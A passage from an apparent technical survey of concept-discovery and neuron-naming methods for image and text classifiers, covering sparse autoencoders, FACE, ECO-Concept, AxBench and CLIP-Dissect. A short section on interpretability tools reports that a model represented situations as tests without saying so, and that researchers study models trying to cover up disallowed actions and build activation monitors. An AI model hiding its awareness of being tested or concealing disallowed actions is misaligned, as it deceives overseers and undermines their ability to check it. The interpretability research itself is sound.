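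On artificial images in which 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels, people identified all five from ConceptSHAP's results, compared with an average of 3.9 from PCA, 3.8 from k-means and 3.0 from a version of ACE. A test on animal photographs also favoured ConceptSHAP, but it used only ten people and three concepts per method.

High completeness does not guarantee a detailed explanation. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier of film reviews, but two mostly collected negative remarks and the other two mostly positive ones. There is little else to recover from a classifier with only two classes. The network that rebuilds the activation can also combine the concepts in ways that the explanation does not show, so the SURF benchmark by Kumar and Ahuja uses a much simpler function instead.

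*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) avoids the extra network by computing completeness from the classifier's own weights. It also lets a concept span several directions, since one direction may not capture both a wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen at an angle. MCD groups activations that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, then uses PCA within each group to find the directions that span it.

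Any part of an activation outside all the concepts goes into a remainder. In the last layer, the contributions of the concepts, the remainder and a constant add up to the logit. For a class with weights w, completeness is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²,

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to every concept. In the zebra example, w = (1, −0.5, 0) gives |w|² = 1.25 and |w⊥|² = 0.08, so η is 0.93. The two concepts explain the patch's logit perfectly, but another patch could have an activation that they don't fully cover.

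In a photograph of a police van, MCD found five concepts that roughly correspond to windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. All five raised the logit, while the remainder, mostly background, lowered it. The five concepts had a completeness of only 0.5, so half of the squared length of the weights lay outside them.

Across ten classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach that level, compared with 146.7 for PCA. This comparison overstates MCD's advantage, because each of its concepts had about 44 dimensions, or roughly 210 in total. The number of dimensions in each concept may be why people in the HU-MCD study found MCD's concepts even harder to match than ACE's.

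### Fitting the concepts to the predictions

NMF minimises the error in rebuilding activations, but errors of the same size can have very different effects on the prediction. If the rebuilt zebra patch is (4, 3, 2) instead of (4, 3, 3), the logit doesn't change, because the third unit has a weight of zero. If it is (3, 3, 3), the logit falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

FACE adds the prediction to the objective. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, minimise

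½‖A − UW‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q),

where p holds the class probabilities computed from the original activations and q those computed from the rebuilt ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero if they are the same. The user sets λ, which controls how much the predictions count.

The table shows results for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Insertion measures how quickly accuracy recovers as the most important concepts are added back to an empty activation, and deletion measures how quickly accuracy falls as they are removed. Higher is better for both.

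| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

ICE reconstructed the activations most accurately but preserved the predictions least well, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence of faithfulness. The methods can differ widely on individual classes. Of the train images that the network had classified correctly, only 40% kept the right label after CRAFT reconstructed their activations, compared with 100% for FACE.

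FACE's training objective rewards something close to what the insertion and deletion tests measure, so its lead is partly expected. Its mathematical guarantee is also loose. A divergence of 0.22 ensures only that, on average, at most about 33 percentage points of probability have moved between classes.

FACE's concepts may also be less intuitive. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. The network may well use wrinkles as a clue, but editing the hair and the face separately would test this more directly. Bhusal and colleagues did not study whether people understand FACE's concepts. They also used only images that the network classified correctly, which can hide the reasons for its mistakes.

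FACE works only with convolutional networks, and this kind of method is hard to adapt to vision transformers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports that a related decomposition scored 0.98 on insertion for a transformer but only 0.02 on deletion. Many transformers make their prediction from a separate summary vector rather than from the patches, so removing a concept from the patches may have little effect. MCD worked on Swin, a transformer that averages its patches instead.

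### How sparse autoencoders work

ICE, CRAFT and FACE usually explain one class at a time with a few dozen concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of concepts from all the classes together. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(aE + b), â = zD.

The encoder multiplies the activation a by a matrix E, adds b and applies a function σ that sets many results to zero. Its output, z, contains the amount of each concept. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each row of D by the matching amount in z and adding up the results. In the notation used above, z is a row of U, and D is W.

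Training minimises the reconstruction error, and a further rule keeps most amounts at zero. The original version adds a penalty on the size of the amounts:

loss = ‖a − zD‖² + λ Σ_j z_j.

TopK keeps only the K largest amounts for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated patch can use more concepts than a plain one. JumpReLU sets amounts below a threshold to zero.

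An SAE usually has far more concepts than the layer has units, because a network may need to represent thousands of concepts. Any one patch contains only a few of them, so concepts can share units without much confusion. For example, in a layer with two units, three concepts could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, so only the first concept is detected.

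If the first two are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. Sparsity matters because this interference gets worse as more concepts are active together.

Because SAEs train in batches like other neural networks, they can handle very large datasets. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained them on over 250 million patch activations that DINOv2, a vision transformer, produced from ImageNet images. Researchers also use SAEs widely on language models.

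### Different runs, different concepts

SAEs rebuild activations well, but two training runs can return very different concepts. Fel and colleagues trained each of several methods four times on the same DINOv2 data, changing only the random seed. Each method had 2,000 concepts and set about 90% of the concept amounts to zero. They matched concepts across runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs.

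| Method | Variance of activations explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF accept negative activations. With the TopK SAE, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. An explanation based on a single run may therefore include concepts that would not appear in a second run.

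The archetypal SAE in the last row requires each concept to be a weighted average of real activations. To keep this manageable, the researchers reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres C and set

D = MC + Λ.

Each row of M contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and the relaxed version allows a small correction Λ. An ordinary SAE can place a concept anywhere in activation space, including in directions that no image produces.

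The constraint has benefits besides stability. On collages of four objects, the relaxed version recovered the individual objects with 94 to 96% accuracy, compared with 80 to 83% for ordinary SAEs. Its concepts also aligned better with the weights that classifiers use for their classes. Some of the stability may come from the initialisation, though, because the published code starts every run with the concepts at cluster centres.

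*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes the encoder instead, solving for the best amounts separately for each activation. A single pass through a linear encoder can get the amounts wrong, as in the example with 0.5 and 0.5, where the new method would give the correct 1 and 1. Across four vision and language settings, the method made the dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE methods, and the amounts 35.9% more consistent. Solving for each activation separately is presumably slower.

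In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable concepts carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while individual unstable ones have little effect. Together, however, the unstable concepts often span the same subspace in every run, so they are not necessarily noise. For example, two runs may recover the same plane but different pairs of directions within it. This supports MCD's use of subspaces. In practice, it makes sense to train an SAE several times and name only the concepts that recur.

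### A concept layer for a vision-language model

In *CFM*, first released in January 2026, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues use an SAE to build concepts into a general-purpose vision model. They trained the SAE on CLIP's activations for individual image patches, after smoothing these activations so that they are similar across similar regions. The SAE has 8,192 concepts, with an average of 12 active per patch.

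A Matryoshka objective requires the first part of the concept list to reconstruct the activation without the rest, so the early concepts become general and the later ones add detail. CFM also links concepts that appear in the same patches. If "ship" is nearly always active where "sailboat" is, CFM treats "ship" as the parent. It then names each concept using CLIP's text encoder, taking the parents into account.

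Five people rated each of about 1,000 concepts. They judged more than half to be mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least "somewhat consistent".

Using the concept layer reduces accuracy only slightly. A linear classifier using CFM's concepts was 78.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one using CLIP's activations directly. When CFM divided images into labelled regions, its average score was 41.3, compared with 41.4 for the model it was built on. Users can also change the output by changing a concept. For example, removing "cake" took the cake out of an image caption but left the drink.

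These results are for models that take CFM's concepts as input. For a classifier already trained on other activations, CFM serves only as a concept extractor.

### Choosing the number of concepts

Using too few concepts merges things that the network treats differently, and using too many splits one thing into several. For FACE, the insertion and deletion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts per class and then levelled off. CRAFT's usual setting is also 25. Changing the number of concepts in NMF may change the whole dictionary, so the user has to examine every concept again, whereas increasing it in PCA only adds new directions to the existing ones.

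No single number of concepts suits every network. With five MCD concepts, completeness was 0.89 for a standard ResNet-50 but only 0.49 for a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure. Even with 30 concepts, completeness for the newer network was lower than for the standard one with three. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which builds a new classifier from CRAFT-style concepts, includes a separate step to choose how many to use.

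Larger dictionaries can also make individual concepts less consistent. When Wittenmayer and colleagues increased CFM from about 4,000 to 16,000 concepts, a score for how consistently each concept marks the same kind of region fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 78.2% to 78.6%.

A sensible procedure is to add concepts until the rebuilt activations stop giving better predictions on new images, then check that the concepts recur in other runs. People recognise concepts less reliably in long lists, so it is better to show only the few with the largest contributions in the explanation and combine the others into one remainder. If the remainder is large, the reader should know that most of the prediction is still unexplained.

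Choosing a layer involves a similar compromise. In a ResNet-50, reconstruction and importance scores were best near the output, where the contributions add up to the logit, but concepts of the same class also tend to merge there. Someone who needs finer concepts can use CRAFT's sub-concepts from an earlier layer, although the measure of their influence is then less exact.

Even a faithful list of concepts may not reveal the network's mistakes. Fel and colleagues recommend also checking how often each concept is the most important one in an image, and how often the network classifies those images correctly. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. Peel texture also explained why the network mistook an orange for a lemon.

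## Discovering concepts inside text models

ACE and CRAFT begin by cutting photographs into pieces, and a patch of stripes is recognizable on its own. Text is harder to divide. In "The waiter took our order and we next saw him an hour later", no single word expresses slow service, so splitting the sentence into words would lose the concept. Using whole sentences preserves it, but a longer sentence might also contain a second concept, like praise for the food. Some concepts, such as sarcasm, may build up over a paragraph.

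The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it. For example, "cold" is a complaint when it describes soup but praise when it describes beer. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, handle this by passing information between tokens (words or pieces of words) at every layer, so in later layers the activation for "cold" reflects its context. This helps a discovery method tell the meanings apart, but it also makes a concept harder to locate, because the activation for "soup" may contain the information that the soup was cold.

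### Clustering words in context

In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues used these context-dependent activations to discover concepts in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran a large collection of sentences through BERT, recorded the activation for each occurrence of a word, and clustered the occurrences. The clustering starts with every occurrence in its own group. It then repeatedly merges the two groups A and B with the lowest value of

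n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²,

where n is the number of occurrences in a group and μ is their average activation. Suppose "bank" in "river bank" has the activation (1, 4), "shore" has (1, 5), and "bank" in "savings bank" has (5, 1). Merging the first two costs ½ × 1 = 0.5, while merging the two occurrences of "bank" costs ½ × 25 = 12.5. The river bank therefore joins the shore, although the words differ.

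A concept here is a group of words with a shared linguistic relationship. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives examples ranging from words starting with "anti-" to direct objects and the names of capital cities. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT's lower layers mostly group words by their form and its higher layers by their meaning. Some word groups, such as the names of demographic groups, matched no standard linguistic category. The researchers also released a dataset with 174 concept labels and about a million annotated word occurrences.

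As in ACE, each occurrence belongs to only one group. The method also finds a concept only if a word expresses it, so it would probably miss slow service in the sentence about the waiter. Because BERT had not been trained for a particular task, the groups show which distinctions BERT makes but not which ones a sentiment classifier built on it would use.

### Factorising a text classifier's activations

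COCKATIEL, which Jourdan, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a trained classifier instead. It follows CRAFT closely, applying non-negative matrix factorisation to the classifier's last-layer activations for many excerpts and then using Sobol indices to rank the resulting concepts by importance.

ICE has a list of numbers for each position in an image, but COCKATIEL has only one list per excerpt, so it locates concepts by occlusion. It hides a word or clause and records how far the amount of the concept falls. Suppose "The waiter was rude but the soup was great" contains 1.2 units of a concept. If hiding "the waiter was rude" lowers the amount to 0.1 and hiding "the soup was great" lowers it only to 1.1, the explanation highlights the first clause. This shows which words produce the concept but doesn't measure how much the concept matters to the prediction.

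COCKATIEL leaves the classifier unchanged, so it suits a model that is already in use. But its factorisation does not favour concepts that people can understand.

### Training with a language model as judge

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a classifier that, like EDUCE and ConRAT, finds its own concepts and bases its predictions on them. ECO-Concept makes comprehensibility part of the training.

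For every word, ECO-Concept computes an attention score for each of 20 concepts. The concepts compete, so a word usually counts towards only a few of them. The model then adds up each concept's scores over the whole text, which allows several parts of a passage to contribute to one concept. For example, if a concept has scores of 0.8 for "waiter", 0.7 for "rude" and 0.1 for "soup", its total is 1.6. The model passes the 20 totals to a linear classifier.

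Training works as follows:

1. Train the model to classify texts, while making the examples of each concept similar to one another and different from those of other concepts.
2. For each concept, show GPT-4o the ten texts with the highest scores, including the score of every word. GPT-4o either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports that it found no relation.
3. Give the summary to GPT-4o-mini, which marks the related words in 100 further texts.
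4. Continue training to reduce the squared difference between these marks and the model's own scores, giving more weight to concepts that matter more to the predictions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the summaries stop changing, which happened within three rounds.

In the example above, if GPT-4o-mini marks "waiter" and "rude" but not "soup", the difference is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.14. A concept whose summary fails to predict its scores gets a larger penalty. If GPT-4o found no relation, the target is zero for every word, so training suppresses the concept.

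The paper defines the distinctiveness loss as a negative distance between concepts and also gives it a negative weight. The two signs cancel, so training with the loss as written would pull the concepts together. Anyone implementing the method may want to check the sign.

Sun and colleagues tested ECO-Concept on reviews of restaurants, beer, hotels and films, on news articles, on real and fake news from Twitter, and on citations in scientific papers. On all seven datasets, it was at least as accurate as an ordinary classifier using the same language model, RoBERTa. The biggest gain was on restaurant reviews, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.7%.

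GPT-4o could summarise 60 to 85% of ECO-Concept's concepts, depending on the dataset, compared with 35 to 65% of COCKATIEL's. This comparison is biased towards ECO-Concept, whose training rewards concepts that GPT-4o can summarise. Tests with people are better evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in an intruder test with four highlighted texts, where random guessing would score 25%. ConceptSHAP is the completeness-based method of Yeh and colleagues, and ProtoTEx explains predictions using typical training examples.

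| Dataset | ECO-Concept | COCKATIEL | ConceptSHAP | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 76.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Beer | 75.0 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Hotels | 76.7 | 66.7 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Films | 90.0 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| News articles | 90.0 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Twitter news | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 73.3 |
| Citations | 70.0 | 68.3 | 43.3 | 35.0 |

Three people judged each of a method's 20 concepts, so each figure is based on about 60 answers. ECO-Concept therefore leads COCKATIEL by around six to eight answers on four of the datasets, but by only one on Twitter news and citations.

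In a second test, 24 people tried to predict the model's output for 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. They were right 80.8% of the time on beer and 70.8% on news without explanations, compared with 98.3% and 86.7% with ECO-Concept's explanations. COCKATIEL's explanations helped almost as much, with accuracies of 96.7% and 83.3%, a difference of one or two answers.

Both methods clearly helped, but the test was fairly easy. The explanations showed how much each concept contributed to the classes, so participants could partly read off the prediction. They had also seen each text once before, without an explanation. Predicting the output for new texts, as in CRAFT's user study, would be a harder test of whether people understood the model.

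ECO-Concept needed about 22% more computation than COCKATIEL, although it doesn't use GPT-4o after training. The extra computation seems worthwhile for a new classifier. COCKATIEL is the better choice for an existing classifier, because ECO-Concept explains only its own predictions.

### How well directions detect known concepts

There is usually no correct answer to compare discovered concepts against. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing whether directions in a language model's activations can detect known concepts. It tests two layers in each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

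The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for these models. The researchers sampled 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they assembled 144 training passages, half of which contained the concept, and about 72 test passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages containing the concept for less than $0.00006 each. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept "tree bark", a hard negative could be a passage about a barking dog.

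The simplest method is almost the same as FastCAV. It computes a vector w by taking the average activation of passages with the concept and subtracting the average activation of passages without it. A token with activation h then gets the score h·w. If the average is (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 2) without it, w is (2, −1), and a token with activation (4, 1) scores 7. AxBench compares this method with a linear probe trained on the same passages.

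An SAE already has thousands of directions, or features, so the researchers only had to choose one. One method took the feature whose published label named the concept, and the other took the feature that best separated the training passages.

AxBench also tests steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, to bring the concept into the text. A language model gives the result three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero. The table gives averages over the four layers, with detection measured by AUC.

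| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for both tasks. LoRA adapts a model by training a small set of added weights.

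The difference between averages detected concepts as well as any other method, while an SAE feature chosen by its label did far worse. Using the training passages to choose the feature instead closed about 90% of the gap. The SAEs therefore contained useful directions for most of the concepts, but choosing by label often selected the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. In this test, a wrong label also makes a good feature seem to fail, because the passages are written to match the label.

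Counting words reached an AUC of 0.914 without using the model's activations. GPT-4o-mini probably expressed most of the concepts in obvious words, so the benchmark is a poor test for concepts that a writer may only imply, such as slow service. Adding 3,600 passages without the concept, which made it as rare as 1%, hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

The steering results show that moving along a direction that recognises a concept may not change what the model writes in the intended way. The linear probe was nearly the best method at detection but one of the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features by their detection accuracy did not improve steering either.

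Later work supports the detection result but partly revises the one on steering. Feldhus and Kopf cite negative results from Smith and colleagues (2025), who also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes. But Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAEs could come close to LoRA's steering score on AxBench when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. This suggests that poor feature selection lowered the SAEs' score in the original comparison. It also means that SAEs need labelled examples to steer well, which removes much of their advantage over simpler methods.

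If the user can already name the concept, the difference between averages is the sensible first choice. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought of, a use that AxBench does not test.

### Concepts that span a whole passage

A typical SAE for a language model analyses one token at a time. If 50 features are active for each token, a passage of 300 tokens produces 15,000 feature activations, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the language model's activations over each conversation turn (one message from the user or the model) and trained the SAE on these averages. The same passage then has only 50 active features.

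In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. These preliminary results suggest that averaged features are better for identifying the theme of a passage and ordinary ones for its details.

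### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

An SAE can also find themes in a collection of texts, much like a topic model. HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for themes that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one. A description might be "mentions being surprised or shocked", which is more specific than the word list a topic model returns.

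On real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the competing methods, including BERTopic. It also needed far less computation than methods in which a language model proposes the themes directly.

To explain a classifier with HypotheSAEs, one could use the classifier's logit as the outcome. Because the embeddings come from a separate model, HypotheSAEs would be an extractor, and the selected features would form a surrogate. A feature could predict the logit well without influencing it, as with the service topic in a regression on topic proportions.

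Girrbach and Akata made the connection to topic models explicit in 2025. They extended LDA from words to embeddings and showed that fitting the extended model leads to the training objective of an SAE. Each feature then acts as a small topic. Their method, SAE-TM, trains the SAE once and can then merge its features into any number of topics, whereas LDA requires fitting a new model for each number. SAE-TM's topics scored higher on coherence than those of the other models they tested, although coherence scores are a poor guide to what people understand.

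An SAE can assign several themes to a text, which standard BERTopic cannot. Unlike LDA's proportions, the amounts it gives to the themes don't have to add up to one. Suppose a review has 70 words about food and 30 about service, and the writer adds 100 words about price. In LDA, the share of food would fall from about 0.7 to about 0.35, even though the remarks about food are the same. An SAE's amount for food need not fall, but it might, because many embedding models scale every embedding to the same length.

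Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is easier to check than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) because it assigns individual words to topics. SAE features require a separate step to find the words responsible, and they can change from one training run to the next. For a small collection of documents with familiar themes, LDA is probably enough.

### Turning activations directly into text

All of these methods return directions or groups that somebody still has to interpret. Since late 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have worked on tools that translate activations into sentences. In December 2025, they introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

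A natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description serves the same role as the short list of active concepts in an SAE.

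The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

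This confirmation matters because training does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions. A description could include a false detail that the second copy does not use, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Someone using such a tool to explain a classifier should treat its sentences as suggestions for concepts to test.

The J++ lens is a simpler but less expressive tool that reads out the concepts at a layer using a single linear map. Its predecessor, the J-lens, averages gradients over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. To build the J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activations, fit a separate map to each cluster and combine the maps using learned weights that mostly discard the poor ones. In their tests, the new lens more reliably found the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

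These tools reflect a change in what laboratories expect from this research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). On 3 December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less about how they reached an answer.

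Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates why models behave in unwanted ways, such as trying to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what a model represented internally when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced its decision.

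## Naming discovered concepts and single network units

The directions that most discovery methods return have no names, because nothing in training ties them to words. Single units have no names either. In a convolutional network, a unit (also called a neuron, channel or filter) produces one number for each position in the image, and these numbers form its activation map.

The usual way to name a unit or direction is to look at the inputs that activate it most. But these are its most extreme cases, and a viewer tends to read a single theme into them. If a unit responds to blue, and the ten bluest photographs in a collection all show underwater scenes, a viewer would probably call the unit "underwater". *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) reports a similar unit that both its naming tool and human annotators got wrong. For other units, the names mostly fitted the top 0.1% of images but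 often had little to do with images from the top 1% and 5%, although names of colours held up better than names of objects.

The theme can also change with the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in BERT that seem to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. People may also choose different words for the same examples, as they did when naming ACE's concepts.

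### Matching units to labelled regions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first widely used method for naming units automatically. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled most concepts pixel by pixel. For each unit, it works as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
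3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked and labelled pixels across the whole dataset.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

For example, take 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each. The unit marks 0.5% of the 10 million pixels, or 50,000. If 200,000 pixels show water and 20,000 of these are among the marked ones, the IoU is

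20,000 / (50,000 + 200,000 − 20,000) = 0.087.

The unit gets the name "water", although 60% of the pixels it marks show something else. It would still pass if only 10,000 of the marked pixels showed water. A concept that covers 1,500 pixels could never pass, because even a unit that marked all of them would have an IoU of only 0.03. The cut-off is therefore easier to meet for common concepts than for rare ones.

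Bau and colleagues asked people whether the method's names for units in AlexNet described the image patches that activated those units most. People had already found these units interpretable. They agreed with 37% of the method's names in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the last, compared with 82% and 91% for names written by people. Broden has few suitable words for the simple patterns in early layers. For one unit in a middle layer, the method assigned the name "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines".

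One experiment tested whether single units are worth naming by rotating the activation space at random, so that each new axis mixed many units. The number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Units are therefore easier to name than random directions, but a discovery method may still find better directions than single units.

### Names that combine concepts

A single word often describes a unit poorly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) builds names with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In the example above, suppose 150,000 of the 200,000 water pixels are blue, and the unit marks only 2,000 of the blue ones. "Water AND NOT blue" then covers 50,000 pixels, of which the unit marks 18,000. The IoU rises from 0.087 to 18,000/82,000, or 0.22.

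There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept, and again keeps the ten best. In a scene classifier, allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase is expected because a search that allows long formulas can still choose a short one, so a long formula is worth checking on new images. Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents an exact search that always finds it.

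The longer names can correct serious mistakes. Network Dissection called one unit "bullring", but the unit's formula listed baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts, so any single name for these units would be misleading. Other formulas looked odd only because Broden had no label for the right concept. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that detects vertical rails.

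*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each, so that the explanations don't focus only on extreme cases.

### Replacing the labelled masks with a segmentation model

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove the need for labelled images. The user can list any concepts, and CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmentation model, marks them in the images. The search for formulas then proceeds as before, with five activation ranges per unit.

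On a scene classifier, CAT-Seg's masks seemed to work as well as human ones. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks and 0.070 with human ones. But each score uses the same masks that produced the name, so a segmenter that consistently mistakes one object for another can still score well. The names changed more than the scores. The two versions shared 82 to 91% of their concepts in the three lowest ranges, 70% in the next and only 56% in the highest, the range that people usually inspect.

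Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player", but CAT-Seg often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. For 19% of the concepts in the highest range, the two versions chose things that appeared together in at most half of the relevant images. Human labels are sometimes wrong too, so 56% measures agreement rather than accuracy.

The open vocabulary is most useful where no suitable labels exist. For a bird classifier, masks from a dataset of general scenes produced names such as "pool table" and "car". In a study with 100 participants, these names averaged 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for the open-vocabulary names. A segmenter with a fixed list of labels often returned "bird" or "animal". People rated these names as a better match to the highlighted regions than the open-vocabulary ones (3.83 against 3.32), but such general names don't help explain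 how the classifier tells birds apart.

### Choosing a name with CLIP

CLIP-Dissect needs neither masks nor labels. It scores every image against every candidate name with CLIP, records the unit's average activation on each image, and picks the name whose scores best match the activations. Its preferred measure is based on

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where p(t | B) is the probability that name t fits all the images in B, the unit's most activating images. The second term lowers the score of names that fit the top images of many other units as well, and λ sets how much this counts.

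Each output unit of a classifier stands for a known class, which makes it possible to check the names a method gives these units. Choosing from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of a ResNet-50's output units correctly. With plain cosine similarity between scores and activations, it named only 16% correctly. CLIP-Dissect took about 4 minutes to name the units of five layers, compared with over 4 hours for Network Dissection.

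Hidden units are harder to name. Two evaluators compared the names of randomly chosen units with the ten images that most activated each unit, and gave an average score of 65.5%, counting "maybe" as half. In a larger study, online raters gave the names 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave random names 2.61, so a rating without such a baseline is hard to interpret. Typical errors include naming a unit "zebra" when it probably detects stripes.

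Cropping the images can help with this kind of error. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) name directions instead of units. They select the images in which a direction is most active overall, then crop each to the part that feeds into the layer position where the direction is most active. Their method named one direction "underwater" when it used whole images and "blue" when it used crops.

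In a test with ten directions, each representing a known class, the method found suitable words for all but "frog", which it labelled "mating". It did worse on directions from an early layer of an animal classifier, where it labelled one that seemed to represent white as "inbox". This may be because CLIP learned from captions, which seldom describe a patch of plain colour.

### Descriptions written by a language model

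A language model can write a description instead of choosing from a list. For text models, the prompt usually contains excerpts with the activating words marked. *ADAG* (2026) also instructs the language model to base the description only on words before the activation, because the network being explained has not yet processed the rest.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score a description, they gave it to a language model, which predicted the neuron's activation on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

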